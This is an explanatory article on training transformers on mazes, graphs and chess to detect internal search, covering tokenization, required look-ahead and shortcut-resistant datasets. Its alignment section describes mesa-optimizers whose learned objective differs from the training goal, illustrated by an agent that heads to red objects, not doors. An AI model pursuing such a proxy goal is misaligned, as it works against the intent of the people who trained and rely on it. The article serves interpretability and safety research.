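# Training transformers on mazes, chess and other planning tasks to find and study internal search

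## What the method is and why researchers use it

To find out whether a neural network plans ahead, researchers can train one on tasks that seem to require planning, such as solving mazes, finding routes through graphs or playing chess, and then examine its internal computation. They want to know whether the network compares possible futures before it gives an answer, as a hand-written chess program does, or applies many learned rules of thumb to the current position. Training on a task that rewards planning makes the network more likely to develop an internal search. People also already know how to solve mazes and write chess engines, so researchers have some idea of what a search inside the network would look like. Most of the experiments use transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

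Some researchers train a network specifically for the experiment. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, trained transformers on mazes, which let them control the data, the format and the size of the network. Others study an existing network that plays a game well. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined Leela Chess Zero, an engine that normally pairs its network with a hand-written search program. They studied the network alone, which has 109 million parameters and still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Earlier work had mostly used models trained for research, on tasks that one simple algorithm can solve, and Jenner, Kapur and colleagues wanted to know what networks learn "in the wild". Leela's network is harder to study,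 because any search it performs is probably mixed with many chess-specific rules of thumb, and the researchers did not control its training.

### What happens inside a transformer

A transformer takes its input as a sequence of units called tokens. In a language model, a token is a word or part of a word. In a maze model, it can be a single cell of the maze, and in Leela's network, it is one of the 64 squares of the chessboard. The transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and updates these vectors in a fixed series of layers. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. A model that writes out a path through a maze needs a new forward pass for each step, with its earlier steps added to the input. Leela's network needs only one pass to choose a move.

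*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer's layers in a way that suits this kind of study. Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream, which at any depth is the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers alternate with multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers. Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and copy information from some tokens to others. MLP layers process each token's vector separately.

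For token *i*, an attention head computes

$$r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

and adds $W_O r_i$ to that token's stream. Here $x_j$ is the stream of token *j*, and $A_{ij}$ is the share of the head's attention that goes to token *j*. The matrix $W_V$ picks out what to copy and $W_O$ fixes how to write it down. In most language models a head can draw only on the current token and the ones before it, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, but Leela's heads can connect any square with any other.

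Only attention heads can move information about one maze cell, such as the fact that it leads to a dead end, into the vector of another cell. A search along a path must therefore show up in what the heads copy, and the number of layers limits how many copying steps can happen in sequence in a single pass.

### Search, heuristics and look-ahead

In this small maze S is the start, E the exit and F a fork. Dots are open cells and # marks a wall.

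```
#######
##..#E#
##.##.#
#SF##.#
##.##.#
##....#
#######
```

At the fork F, a solver must go up or down. Stepping towards the exit works in many mazes, but here it leads up into a dead end three cells long. The only route to the exit, E, starts by going down and takes nine steps. A rule like "step towards the exit" is a heuristic, or shortcut, which gives the right answer on many examples without considering future steps. A solver uses look-ahead if information about later steps affects its current choice, for instance if it traces the upper branch, meets the dead end and goes down instead. It performs search if it considers several candidate paths and selects among them by some test, which in this maze would mean tracing both branches and keeping the one that reaches E.

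Look-ahead is a weaker claim than search, because a solver may follow only one line. Erik Jenner explains in a post with the same title as the chess paper that the team chose the word for this reason. Their experiments used positions with one clearly best line of play and showed that the network represents future moves (each a single turn by one player) along that line. A network could in principle examine one promising line and, if it turns out badly, switch to a safe alternative without comparing anything. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* later reported evidence that the same network considers several lines.

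In *Understanding Search in Transformers*, the proposal that started the maze project, Michael Ivanitskiy pointed out that a model which reliably takes the right turn at the first fork must in some sense have solved the whole maze before writing its first step. In a maze without loops, a wrong turn leads to the exit only if the path doubles back. This makes mazes convenient for studying internal search, but the argument holds only if the model is reliable, because a model that just steps towards the exit will also get many first forks right.

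A model could also solve the maze in advance without search in the sense above. *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* (tilker, 2023) includes among the maze team's hypotheses a procedure that repeatedly discards cells with only one open neighbour, except the start and the goal. In the maze above, it would erase the upper branch cell by cell until only the solution remained. This procedure uses the whole structure of the maze but never compares candidate paths.

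### Why alignment researchers look for search

Much of the interest comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching and the cap itself does none. Training a neural network is also an optimization process, since it searches over the network's parameters. If the trained network runs a search of its own, they call it a mesa-optimizer, and they call the objective it uses to select outputs the mesa-objective.

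The worry is that the mesa-objective may differ from the training objective. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives an example involving mazes. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, the agent may navigate skilfully to the red objects, because it has learned to navigate mazes but has not learned the intended goal.

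On this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its behaviour, so researchers cannot tell by watching a model solve mazes and have to examine its internals. They also hope that locating the search might let them identify its goal, or replace the goal while leaving the ability intact, which the literature calls retargeting the search.

Finding search in a game network would not necessarily mean finding a mesa-optimizer in this full sense. Jenner thinks any search in Leela's network is specific to chess and may not explicitly represent winning as the objective, and that the network probably has no goal that one could swap out. For the same reason, Jenner considers the chess results interesting science but only mildly useful for AI safety. Researchers also use the term differently. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, in *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization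 Algorithms in Transformers*, apply "mesa-optimization" to a learned process that runs within the forward pass of ordinary sequence models.

### What would count as finding it

The research programme took its name from *Searching for Search*, a post by NicholasKees and janus (2022), written at the AI safety company Conjecture. They proposed training transformers on "searchy" data, such as mazes and chess games, and looking inside them for the mechanisms one would expect good performance to require. They wrote that, when asked whether a system is doing search, "we realize that we don't really understand the question". Hubinger had similarly called optimization "notoriously difficult to define" on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research.

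Familiar search algorithms are a poor guide to what a network might learn. Algorithms such as Monte Carlo tree search, which many game engines use, generate candidates, evaluate them and use the results to refine the next round. People rarely work like this. NicholasKees and janus suggest thinking of search as narrowing a large space of possibilities to one solution. Picking one of 2^N candidates takes N bits of optimization, and researchers can ask where those bits come from.

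A search may narrow its options partly through compression. Chess masters remember a group of pawns as a single unit, which leaves them fewer possibilities to consider, and their advantage in memorizing positions disappears when the pieces are placed at random. Constraints may also narrow the options. Someone planning a long trip knows early on that any good plan involves booking a flight, and a chess player who sees a threat knows that every good plan must deal with it. A network that searched over threats, or over compressed concepts of its own, might never represent a complete sequence of moves, so an experimenter who looked only for lists of candidate moves would miss the search.

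*Searching for Searching for Search* (Hudson, 2024) notes that a search can run over actions, intermediate points such as the chokepoints of a maze, or final outcomes, and that it can generate, eliminate, merge or compare options in almost any order. Hudson wrote a definition broad enough to cover all of this but judged it useless for finding search in a network. Looking for single substeps, such as evaluating an option, seemed more practical. Even so, Hudson doubted that looking for search was worthwhile at all, because many of the algorithms that fit the definition have no overarching goal to discover. *clarifying mesa optimization* warns that any optimizing part of a network probably does not sit in a separate module.

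These objections weaken the maze and chess work less than the wider programme. With a maze, researchers can state and test a narrow hypothesis, such as that the model traces both branches or that it fills in dead ends. A negative result then rules out that algorithm but not others.

### Reasons to expect search and reasons to doubt it

The main reason to expect a model to learn search is that search is compact. NicholasKees and janus argue that a short program that examines the consequences of moves could in principle replace a book of memorized chess openings. Hubinger and colleagues make the same argument with a maze. A general recipe for finding paths takes far fewer words to describe than a list of every turn through a long maze, and it works on all mazes. If training favours simple solutions, it may produce the general recipe. This reason doesn't apply to tic-tac-toe, because a few fixed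 rules are enough to play it perfectly.

They also sketch why variety should matter. Suppose a task contains *N* situations, each needing its own policy, and training can supply *P* bits of optimization in all. Producing a network that can do *x* bits of search for itself uses up *f(x)* of them, and the rest goes into tuning rules that serve only one situation each. Every situation then receives

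$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

As *N* grows, the first term shrinks and the second does not, which increasingly favours a network that searches. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. It assumes, among other things, that the difficulty of learning to search does not depend on the number of situations.

The reason for doubt is that search takes computation. Ivan Vendrov argues in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) that the argument from compactness applies to human programmers, who want short programs and have computer time to spare. The shortest sorting program, for example, is probably one that shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order, but it is too slow to use. Training instead adjusts a network's parameters to get the best answers from a fixed amount of computation per forward pass. A better heuristic could have used every operation that goes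 into evaluating a bad candidate. NicholasKees and janus raise the same doubt and add that a transformer's layers do not share parameters, so training would have to learn a separate routine for evaluating positions at each depth where the search needs one.

Vendrov allows an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes. Where no shortcut exists, search carries little or no penalty, and the preference for simplicity may be enough to favour it. *Searching for Search (old)*, a working draft from Conjecture, places mazes between two extremes: climbing a hill with a single peak, where always stepping upwards is enough, and breaking a cryptographic hash, where the only option is to try one input after another. A maze has plenty of structure, but near the start it is hard to tell which path leads out without exploring more than one. Both sides of the argument therefore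 point to training models on mazes chosen to defeat shortcuts. Finding search in such a model would show that training can produce it under favourable conditions, but not how often it does so elsewhere.

### From chess to mazes and back

The first attempt used chess. At Conjecture, Ivanitskiy, NicholasKees and janus tried to find search in a fairly large transformer trained on human games. Ivanitskiy writes in the maze proposal that the project was more ambitious than they had expected and that it was not clear what finding search would mean. The proposal instead uses simpler toy tasks, which have known solutions and for which a computer can generate as much data as the experiment needs.

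Ivanitskiy took the plan to AI Safety Camp, a research programme on reducing risks from AI. The cohort ran from March to June 2023, according to *Maze Solving Transformer Models*, a participant's summary. The basic experiment was to give a transformer a list of connected cells, a start and a target, and train it to write out the shortest path. The team also planned a laboratory version of the red-door problem, in which it would train a model to reach the nearest cell in a secret set of targets, change the labels on the cells, and see where the model went. In May 2023, before it had results, the team published its hypotheses. It thought it quite possible that the models would learn no systematic search, and expected any search they did learn to run on top of heuristics.

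The project's first paper followed in December 2023. *Understanding Search and Goal Representations in Transformers*, a proposal for a second round at the camp, kept to mazes on the grounds that they are much easier to grade than chess. It also acknowledged that methods developed on toy models are hard to apply to large language models. In June 2024, Jenner and colleagues studied a chess network that other people had trained. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2025) used tasks even simpler than mazes, in which small transformers had to find connections in computer-generated graphs.

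## Choosing the task and writing it as tokens

Before training a model, a researcher chooses a task and decides how to write it as tokens. Both decisions limit what the model can learn and what anyone can later recognise in its activations.

### What the task needs

The researcher needs a large supply of examples with correct answers, and mazes provide them. Ivanitskiy, Sandoval and colleagues (2025) describe a Python library, *maze-dataset*, that generates mazes and solves them with A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. They report an average of 2.8 milliseconds per maze for grids up to 10×10 with one common generator. At that speed, a single processor makes a million mazes in under an hour.

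Difficulty should be adjustable, so that the researcher can find where the model starts to fail. Larger mazes and graphs are usually harder, but a longer solution does not always require more look-ahead. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026), in *Planning with Transformers*, trained small language models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of disks between pegs. Solving it with *n* disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so ten disks take 1,023. A short recursive procedure produces all of these moves without comparing alternatives, so a model could solve very long instances by learning that procedure.

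The task should also make the first step depend on later ones. Tree tasks do this only when solved forwards from the root. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) gave their model a shuffled list of the edges of a 16-node tree, the root, and a goal at the end of some branch. The model had to write the path from root to goal. At the root, nothing about the two children shows which one leads to the goal. But every node below the root has exactly one parent, so a model can follow parents from the goal up to the root without making any choices, then read off the first step. They found that their model mostly did this. This counts as look-ahead, but it never compares two candidate paths. In a maze, a solver working backwards from the exit still has to choose at forks, because the maze's description does not mark which neighbouring cell is nearer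 the start.

The task should have parts that a person can name and check. For example, a researcher who suspects that a network holds a map of a maze can compare that map with the real maze wall by wall.

### Five tasks compared

| Task | Answers and examples | Ways to vary difficulty | Does the first step depend on later ones? | What to look for inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | One path per goal; almost free to generate | Number of nodes, depth | Yes from the root, but working back from the goal involves no choices | Edges, and the chain of parents above the goal |
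| General graphs | Standard graph algorithms; almost free to generate | Number of nodes, distance to the goal | Yes, and working backwards can also involve choices | Which nodes are linked, and which can be reached |
| Mazes | A*; milliseconds each | Grid size, path length, loops | Yes, at forks | Cells, walls and the route |
| Sokoban | Search programs, which also have to confirm that a puzzle is solvable | Number of boxes, size and layout of the room | Yes, and some mistakes are permanent | Planned routes of the player and the boxes |
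| Chess | Strong engines; recorded games and puzzles | Mainly by selecting positions | In some positions | Pieces, threats and future moves |

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them. A box pushed into a corner is stuck there, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable long before the player runs out of moves. In a maze, the player can walk back from a wrong turn.

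Simpler tasks give researchers more control. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* used graphs, which supplied effectively limitless training data. The team could therefore vary the training distribution and see whether a failure to search came from the data or from the network. Chess offers less control but is closer to the situation of a large model with many things to learn at once. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* calls chess "a good compromise between realism and practicality".

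Jenner and colleagues wanted chess positions that Leela could not easily judge by heuristics. They began with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, removed those that a weaker version of Leela could solve and those that Leela itself got wrong, and had 22,500 left. The filtering also changed the mix of puzzles. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% in the original set. A researcher who wants mazes with 15-step paths can generate them directly, so mazes or graphs are the safer choice for a first experiment.

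### Why predicting legal moves does not require search

A model may need a detailed internal map for a task that gives it no reason to search. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes OthelloGPT, a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from game transcripts, without any information about the rules or the board. Players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

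An Othello transcript lists only the squares that the players chose. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) gives the vocabulary as 60 tokens, one for each playable square. To judge whether a move is legal, the model needs the current colour of each disc, so it has to track the flips from the start of the game. Researchers found a representation of the board inside OthelloGPT. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the model as first updating the board, then using it to predict the legal moves.

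Whether a move is legal depends only on the current position. For an empty square, the model can look in each of the eight directions for a run of enemy discs with a friendly disc at the end. The training games consisted of random legal moves, so working out which moves win would not have helped the model either. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, was trained to win, so considering later moves could help it.

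The same would apply to a maze model trained on random walks. It would need to learn where the passages are, but it would not need to learn how to find the exit. An internal map is therefore evidence of search only if the task also rewards the model for choosing well among future paths.

### One maze as a sequence of tokens

This is the 5×5 maze that Ivanitskiy and colleagues use as the library's worked example. S is the start and E is the exit. The drawing has one character for each cell and each gap between cells.

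```
###########
#.......#.#
#.###.#.#.#
#...#.#S..#
#####.#####
#.....#E..#
#.###.###.#
#.#.....#.#
#.#######.#
#.........#
###########
```

The library names each cell by its row and column, counting from zero at the top left, so S is (1,3) and E is (2,3). The two cells are adjacent but separated by a wall, and the route between them takes 15 steps. From S, a solver can go up or right. Both moves leave it two grid squares from E, so it can't choose between them with a rule like "step towards the exit". The passage on the right is a dead end two cells long.

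In the library's text format the maze looks like this, leaving out most of the connections, the middle of the path and the markers that open and close each part:

```
connections   (2,4) <--> (3,4) ;   (1,3) <--> (1,4) ;   ...
origin        (1,3)
target        (2,3)
path          (1,3) (0,3) (0,2) (1,2) ... (2,4) (2,3)
```

Each cell is a single token, so the vocabulary contains 25 cell tokens as well as the connector, the semicolon and the markers. A maze that reaches all 25 cells without loops has 24 connections. Each connection takes four tokens (a cell, the connector, another cell and a semicolon), so the connections take 96 tokens in total. The origin, the target and the markers, including the one that opens the path, bring the prompt to 105 tokens. The model then has to write the 16 cells of the path and a closing marker.

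This format gives the model only the passages between cells, so walls appear as missing connections. The model receives each cell as a separate symbol, so nothing about the token (1,3) shows that it is next to (1,4). In 2023 experiments, Ivanitskiy and colleagues found that the model learned some of the grid's geometry during training, and cells close together in the maze came to have more similar starting vectors.

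The library shuffles the connections and chooses at random which cell of each pair comes first. In an unshuffled list, cells that are close together in the maze might also be close together in the text, and the model could use that as a shortcut. Shuffling forces the model to look connections up. To take one step from (1,3) in this example, it has to find the two entries that mention that cell, the second and twenty-third in the list.

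Removing the semicolons to save space would take away a place where the model can store its map of the maze. Attention heads in this kind of model cannot attend to later tokens, so the vector for the first cell of a connection cannot contain the second, but the semicolon comes after both. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, found first-layer heads that gather the two cells at the semicolon, so its vector comes to represent the whole connection.

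Using one token per cell makes the activations easier to analyse, but it makes testing on larger mazes harder because the model cannot use cell tokens that did not appear in training. Spies and colleagues placed 5×5 and 6×6 mazes within a 7×7 grid so that every token of the larger grid appeared during training. For tests on smaller mazes, the library described in *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets* (Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues, 2023) numbers the cells outwards from the top-left corner, so a small maze uses the same tokens as the corner of a large one.

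### Other ways to write the same maze

The maze-dataset library has 19 settings for its text format, which combine into more than 5.8 million versions. The documentation for its *maze_dataset.tokenization.modular.elements* module lists the main choices. According to the library's PyPI page, some of the tokenization features do not work on macOS.

The table compares the options for the maze above. The lengths cover only the description of the passages or walls.

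| Encoding | Length | What the model gets for free | What it must learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections, one token per cell | 96 tokens | Which cells connect | That the cells form a grid |
| Connections, coordinate pairs | 288 tokens | Which cells connect, and each cell's row and column | To combine two numbers into one cell, and the order of the numbers |
| Walls, one token per cell | 64 tokens | Which neighbouring cells have a wall between them | The grid, and from it the open passages |
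| All grid edges, each marked open or closed | 160 tokens | Passages, walls, and which cells are neighbours | How the neighbours fit together into rows and columns |
| Character grid, row by row | 121 tokens | Every wall and passage in its place | How far apart in the text vertical neighbours are |
| Image, for a convolutional network | 121 pixels | Which pixels are next to each other | Which colours mean wall, passage, start and exit |

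With coordinate pairs, all the cells in a column share a number, so the model can reuse what it learns about that column. By default the library also turns the brackets and comma into tokens, which is why the list triples in length. Pairs also spread the model's decision over several tokens. At S, the choice is between (0,3) and (1,4), and the row number settles it. At a fork between left and right, both options have the same row number, so the model does not have to choose until the column number. A researcher looking for the decision would have to check different token positions in different mazes.

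A wall list is shorter than a connection list because a loop-free *n*×*n* maze has *n*² − 1 connections but only (*n* − 1)² walls. However, it makes the model do more work, because the model has to know which cells are neighbours before it can work out which ones are connected. A connection list gives the connections directly, so the model doesn't need to know that the maze is a grid.

A character grid shows the maze much as a person would draw it. *Efficient Reasoning with Flow Language Models* (2026) uses this format for 10×10 mazes, each of which becomes a board of 21×21 characters. The puzzle and the solved board take 441 tokens each, and two markers bring the total to 884. Each character is always one row of tokens after the character above it, which is 21 tokens here and 11 for a 5×5 maze. The model can learn that distance, but it changes with maze size. Convolutional networks, which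 combine each pixel with those around it, avoid the problem by working on the image directly.

The format also matters for general language models. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same mazes to several models as connection lists and as character grids. When told to reason step by step, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86% of the 5×5 mazes from lists and 34% from grids. Li and colleagues conclude that the models lack a map independent of the format. The gap could also arise because the models had to answer in coordinates, and only the grids required them to work those out first.

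Pictures have a different drawback for studying internal search. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *From Pixels to BFS*, found that models given an image of a maze typically turned it into a text grid and then went through the paths in writing. GPT-5.5 solved 96% of the main set of mazes, but a model that works this way does much of its search in its written output, which researchers can read without examining activations.

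### Squares or moves in chess

A chess model can receive the board itself or the moves that led to it. Leela's network receives the board, with one token per square. So does the design in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), which is used both for Leela and for a model that predicts human moves. Each of Chessformer's square tokens begins with twelve numbers, one for each type of piece in each colour. The number for the piece on that square is 1 and the rest are 0. The standard version adds the same information for the seven previous positions and always shows the board from the side of the player to move.

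Allie, another model that predicts human moves, instead reads a game as a sequence of moves. This gives it the full history, but it has to reconstruct the board, much as OthelloGPT does. When White moves a knight from g1 to f3, for example, g1 becomes empty, but no token represents the current state of that square. To find out what the model represents about g1, a researcher has to train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict the square's contents from the model's vectors for the moves.

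In Leela's network, the square g1 has its own vector in every layer. A researcher can replace that vector with the one from a slightly different chess position and measure how much the choice of move changes. In the maze format, a cell's token appears once for each of the cell's connections, at places that change whenever the connections are shuffled, so no single vector belongs to the cell.

Leela's output method strengthens the link between vectors and squares, because it scores each move using only the final vectors of the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Everything that affects a move's score must therefore reach those two squares by the last layer. Jenner and colleagues guessed that earlier layers would store future moves on their squares in the same way, and their experiments supported this. The encoding does not guarantee it, because attention heads can copy information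 about any square to any other.

Monroe and colleagues used the squares similarly when they broke their human-move model's activations into separate features. Some features were hard to understand from the positions that activated them most strongly alone, but became clear once the researchers could see which squares were responsible.

Giving each square a token does not encode how the squares relate to one another. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) note that many transformers pay less attention to tokens that are further away. This suits text but not chess, where a distant square can matter to a bishop if it lies on the same diagonal. One earlier chess model had a token for every square but measured distance as if the board were a single line of text, so it put two opposite corners furthest apart even though they share a diagonal. Monroe and Chalmers'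 model, Chessformer, adds a learned adjustment to its attention that depends on the position. In small models, this gained 83 rating points over giving each square its own learned position vector.

A readable encoding does not have to make the model weaker. The largest Chessformer model for human play predicts 57.1% of moves correctly with 79 million parameters, while Allie predicts 55.7% with 355 million. The models differ in other ways, so the encoding may not explain the whole gap in accuracy. Move text is still the better choice for comparing a chess model with a language model, since both must infer the current situation from a sequence of events.

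## Building training examples that shortcuts cannot solve

A hard task can still produce mostly easy examples. In some mazes every wrong turn ends after one cell, so a model that checks only the next cell will solve them. If most of the training data is like this, a shortcut scores nearly as well as search. Researchers can avoid this by measuring how far ahead a solver must look in each example and using that measure, rather than graph size or answer length, to build the training data.

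### Required look-ahead

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* defines this measure for graphs whose edges run in one direction. The model receives a list of edges, a start and a goal, and has to name the next vertex on a path to the goal. Let *P* be the correct path, and let the $S_i$ be the paths that leave the start and share no other vertex with *P*. The required look-ahead is

$$L = \min\left(|P|,\ \max_i |S_i|\right)$$

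where the bars stand for length in edges. A solver working forwards from the start can settle the choice by following the branches until one reaches the goal, which takes |*P*| steps. It can also follow them until every wrong branch has run out, which takes as many steps as the longest wrong branch has edges. *L* is the smaller of the two numbers.

The paper's example has the edges 4→1, 8→3, 3→6, 8→4 and 2→3, with start 8 and goal 6. From 8, a solver can go to 3 or 4. The correct path, 8→3→6, and the wrong one, 8→4→1, each have two edges, so *L* = 2. Without the edge 4→1, the wrong branch would stop at 4 and *L* would be 1. The edge 2→3 does not affect *L*, because no path from the start reaches 2.

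A high *L* does not rule out every shortcut. In this example, the only edge into the goal comes from 3, so a model could answer correctly by looking up the goal's parent, without checking that 8 leads there.

The same measure works at any fork in a maze if the solver treats the fork as the start and ignores the passage it came from. Here is the 5×5 maze from the previous section, with the two later forks on the route marked A and B.

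```
###########
#....A..#.#
#.###.#.#.#
#...#.#S..#
#####.#####
#....B#E..#
#.###.###.#
#.#.....#.#
#.#######.#
#.........#
###########
```

| Fork | Steps left to the exit | Longest wrong branch | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| A | 13 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 11 | 2 | 2 |

The route takes 15 steps, but only three involve a choice, and looking four cells ahead is enough for all three. A dataset of long routes may therefore contain very few choices that require looking far ahead.

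### Why random graphs are mostly easy

The simplest way to make graph problems is to generate random graphs, which *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* calls the naive distribution. The paper places the vertices in a line and gives each one up to four parents, chosen at random from the vertices before it. It then picks a start and a goal at random and discards pairs with no path between them.

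These graphs rarely need long look-ahead, partly because their paths are short. A parent is equally likely to be any earlier vertex, so each step backwards tends to cover a large part of the line. In a graph of 41 vertices, going from the last vertex to the first by picking a random parent each time takes about four steps on average. Besides a long correct path, a large *L* requires a long wrong branch from the start that does not rejoin the correct path, because *L* is the smaller of two lengths.

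The team sampled 10 million naive graphs of 41 vertices. *L* was usually 1 or 2. Larger values became exponentially rarer, and the team describes values above 6 as "astronomically unlikely". Adding edges would not have produced larger values, because dense graphs have even shorter paths.

Tests of language models can have the same weakness. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) examines NLGraph, a benchmark of graph problems written as text. Its hard category contains 7,770 graphs with many nodes, but the problems need little look-ahead. The paper introduces DeepRD as a replacement, with ten examples for every combination of look-ahead and number of branches.

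### Three training distributions compared

Examples reliably require long look-ahead only if the researcher designs the graph that way. One option is a star, in which several chains of equal length lead outwards from the start and one of them reaches the goal. But every vertex has only one parent, so a model can trace back from the goal without making any choices, as in the tree task described earlier.

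*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* introduces a "balanced" distribution that removes this shortcut. Its generator works as follows:

1. Choose *L*, giving every value the same probability.
2. Build a chain of *L* edges from the start to the goal.
3. Add wrong branches from the start, each *L* or *L* + 1 edges long.
4. Add a chain of random length that leads into the start, so that the start does not stand out as the only vertex without a parent.
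5. Add extra vertices with up to three parents and three children each, preferring to attach them to vertices that already have many edges. Some vertices then have several parents, and a few have a large number of connections, which defeats rules that work only when every vertex has few.

The team trained the same 6-layer transformer on each distribution, using 883 million examples and graphs of up to 41 vertices. Two branches of 20 edges use all 41 vertices, so *L* can be at most 20. The table gives percentage accuracy on new examples. The columns for individual values of *L* use balanced graphs.

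| Training data | Naive | Star | L = 4 | L = 5 | L = 12 | L = 14 | L = 16 | L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 99 | 81 | 93 | 26 | 40 | 51 | 50 | 49 |
| Star | 65 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 96 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Balanced, L up to 20 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| Balanced, L up to 12 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 67 | 49 |

The naive-trained model's accuracy was 99% on more naive graphs but 26% at *L* = 5. A researcher who tested it only on naive graphs might have concluded that it had learned to search. Its training data included some examples with *L* = 5, but too few to learn from.

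The later rise to about 50% comes from having fewer branches to guess between, not from an improvement in the model. As many as eight branches of length *L* = 5 fit into 41 vertices, but only two fit from *L* = 14, so a model that guesses between the two will be right about half the time.

The model trained on balanced graphs scored at least 96% at every *L*. The model trained on star graphs did almost as well on balanced graphs but scored only 65% on naive ones, so training on long look-ahead in graphs of one shape did not generalize to every other shape.

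The model trained on *L* up to 12 scored 99% at *L* = 13 and 96% at *L* = 14, but it fell to 84% at *L* = 15 and did no better than guessing from *L* = 17 onward. The network was large enough for longer problems, since the same design reached 97% at *L* = 20 when its training data included them. The team's explanation is that nothing in training pushed the learned method to reach much further than the examples required. A model can therefore look well ahead within its training range without having learned a procedure that works at every distance.

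The property to balance depends on what makes the next step hard. In another experiment, the team trained a 7-layer model to write out a depth-first search, which follows one path until it gets stuck and then returns to an earlier fork. The hard steps in this task are long jumps back, which random graphs rarely require. With ordinary training, accuracy fell from 100% on the shortest jumps to 15% on the longest tested. The team raised accuracy on the longest jumps to 87% without designing new graphs, by inserting random amounts of padding between the visited vertices to spread them further apart in the text.

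### Examples can also be too hard

Difficult examples help only if the network can solve them. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) trained 2-layer transformers on random 20-vertex graphs to report which pairs of vertices are connected by a path. A graph counted as solved only if the model got every pair right. The models solved almost all new random graphs, but almost none of the graphs made of two separate ten-vertex chains.

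Ye and colleagues trace the failure to a shortcut based on counting edges. In a random graph, two vertices that both have many edges are probably connected. In the two-chain graphs, the vertices of one chain have the same numbers of edges as those of the other, so counting edges doesn't show whether two vertices are in the same chain.

The network had enough layers to solve the chains. Ye and colleagues prove, for a simplified transformer, that each layer can triple the distance over which the model detects a connection. Two layers can therefore cover nine edges, the length of a ten-vertex chain. But some training graphs had connected pairs more than nine edges apart. Although the model could not trace those connections, it could often get the answer right by counting edges, so training on such examples rewarded the shortcut. When the team removed these graphs from the training data, a standard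 2-layer transformer solved the two-chain test.

Training only on easy graphs did not work either. A 1-layer network can handle paths of up to three edges. When Ye and colleagues limited the training graphs to distances of two, the network learned to handle short chains but failed on longer ones that it had the capacity to solve. A limit of three gave the best overall result, while with a limit of four the network struggled on both short and longer chains. Including a small share of graphs that were too hard did no harm.

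Counting edges may be less useful for choosing a next step than for this task. Still, the result is a reason to raise the difficulty only as far as the network's depth allows, and to check whether the data is at fault before concluding that a network can't learn to search.

### Maze generators and their shortcuts

Most maze experiments generate their mazes with randomized depth-first search, which *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021) describes step by step. The generator starts at an arbitrary cell in a grid where walls surround every cell. It picks a random unvisited neighbour, removes the wall between them and moves there. When the current cell has no unvisited neighbours, the generator returns to the most recent cell that does. The finished maze reaches every cell and has no loops, so exactly one route connects any two cells, as *Datasets for Studying Generalization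 from Easy to Hard Examples* (2021) points out.

The maze-dataset library of Ivanitskiy and colleagues offers this generator and several others. Each one leaves different shortcuts open.

| Generator | Method | Shortcuts that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized depth-first search | Carves long, winding corridors and backs up when stuck | Filling in dead ends; at most steps, following the only passage |
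| Wilson's algorithm | Uses random walks to draw every loop-free maze with equal probability | Filling in dead ends |
| Forkless | Gives each cell at most two open neighbours | Following the passage after the first step |
| Percolation | Opens each wall with probability *p*, independently of the others | Stepping towards the exit, if *p* is high |
| Depth-first search with percolation | Makes a loop-free maze, then opens each remaining wall with probability *p* | Stepping towards the exit, if *p* is high |

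Forkless mazes are the weakest test of search because the only possible choice is at the first step, between two directions if the start lies in the middle of a corridor. Every later step continues along the passage. In Ivanitskiy and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on forkless mazes chose the right first step in 71.5% of new ones, where guessing would succeed at least half the time. At a random later step before the exit, it was right 97.3% of the time. Averaging accuracy over all steps would have hidden how little the model had learned about choosing a direction.

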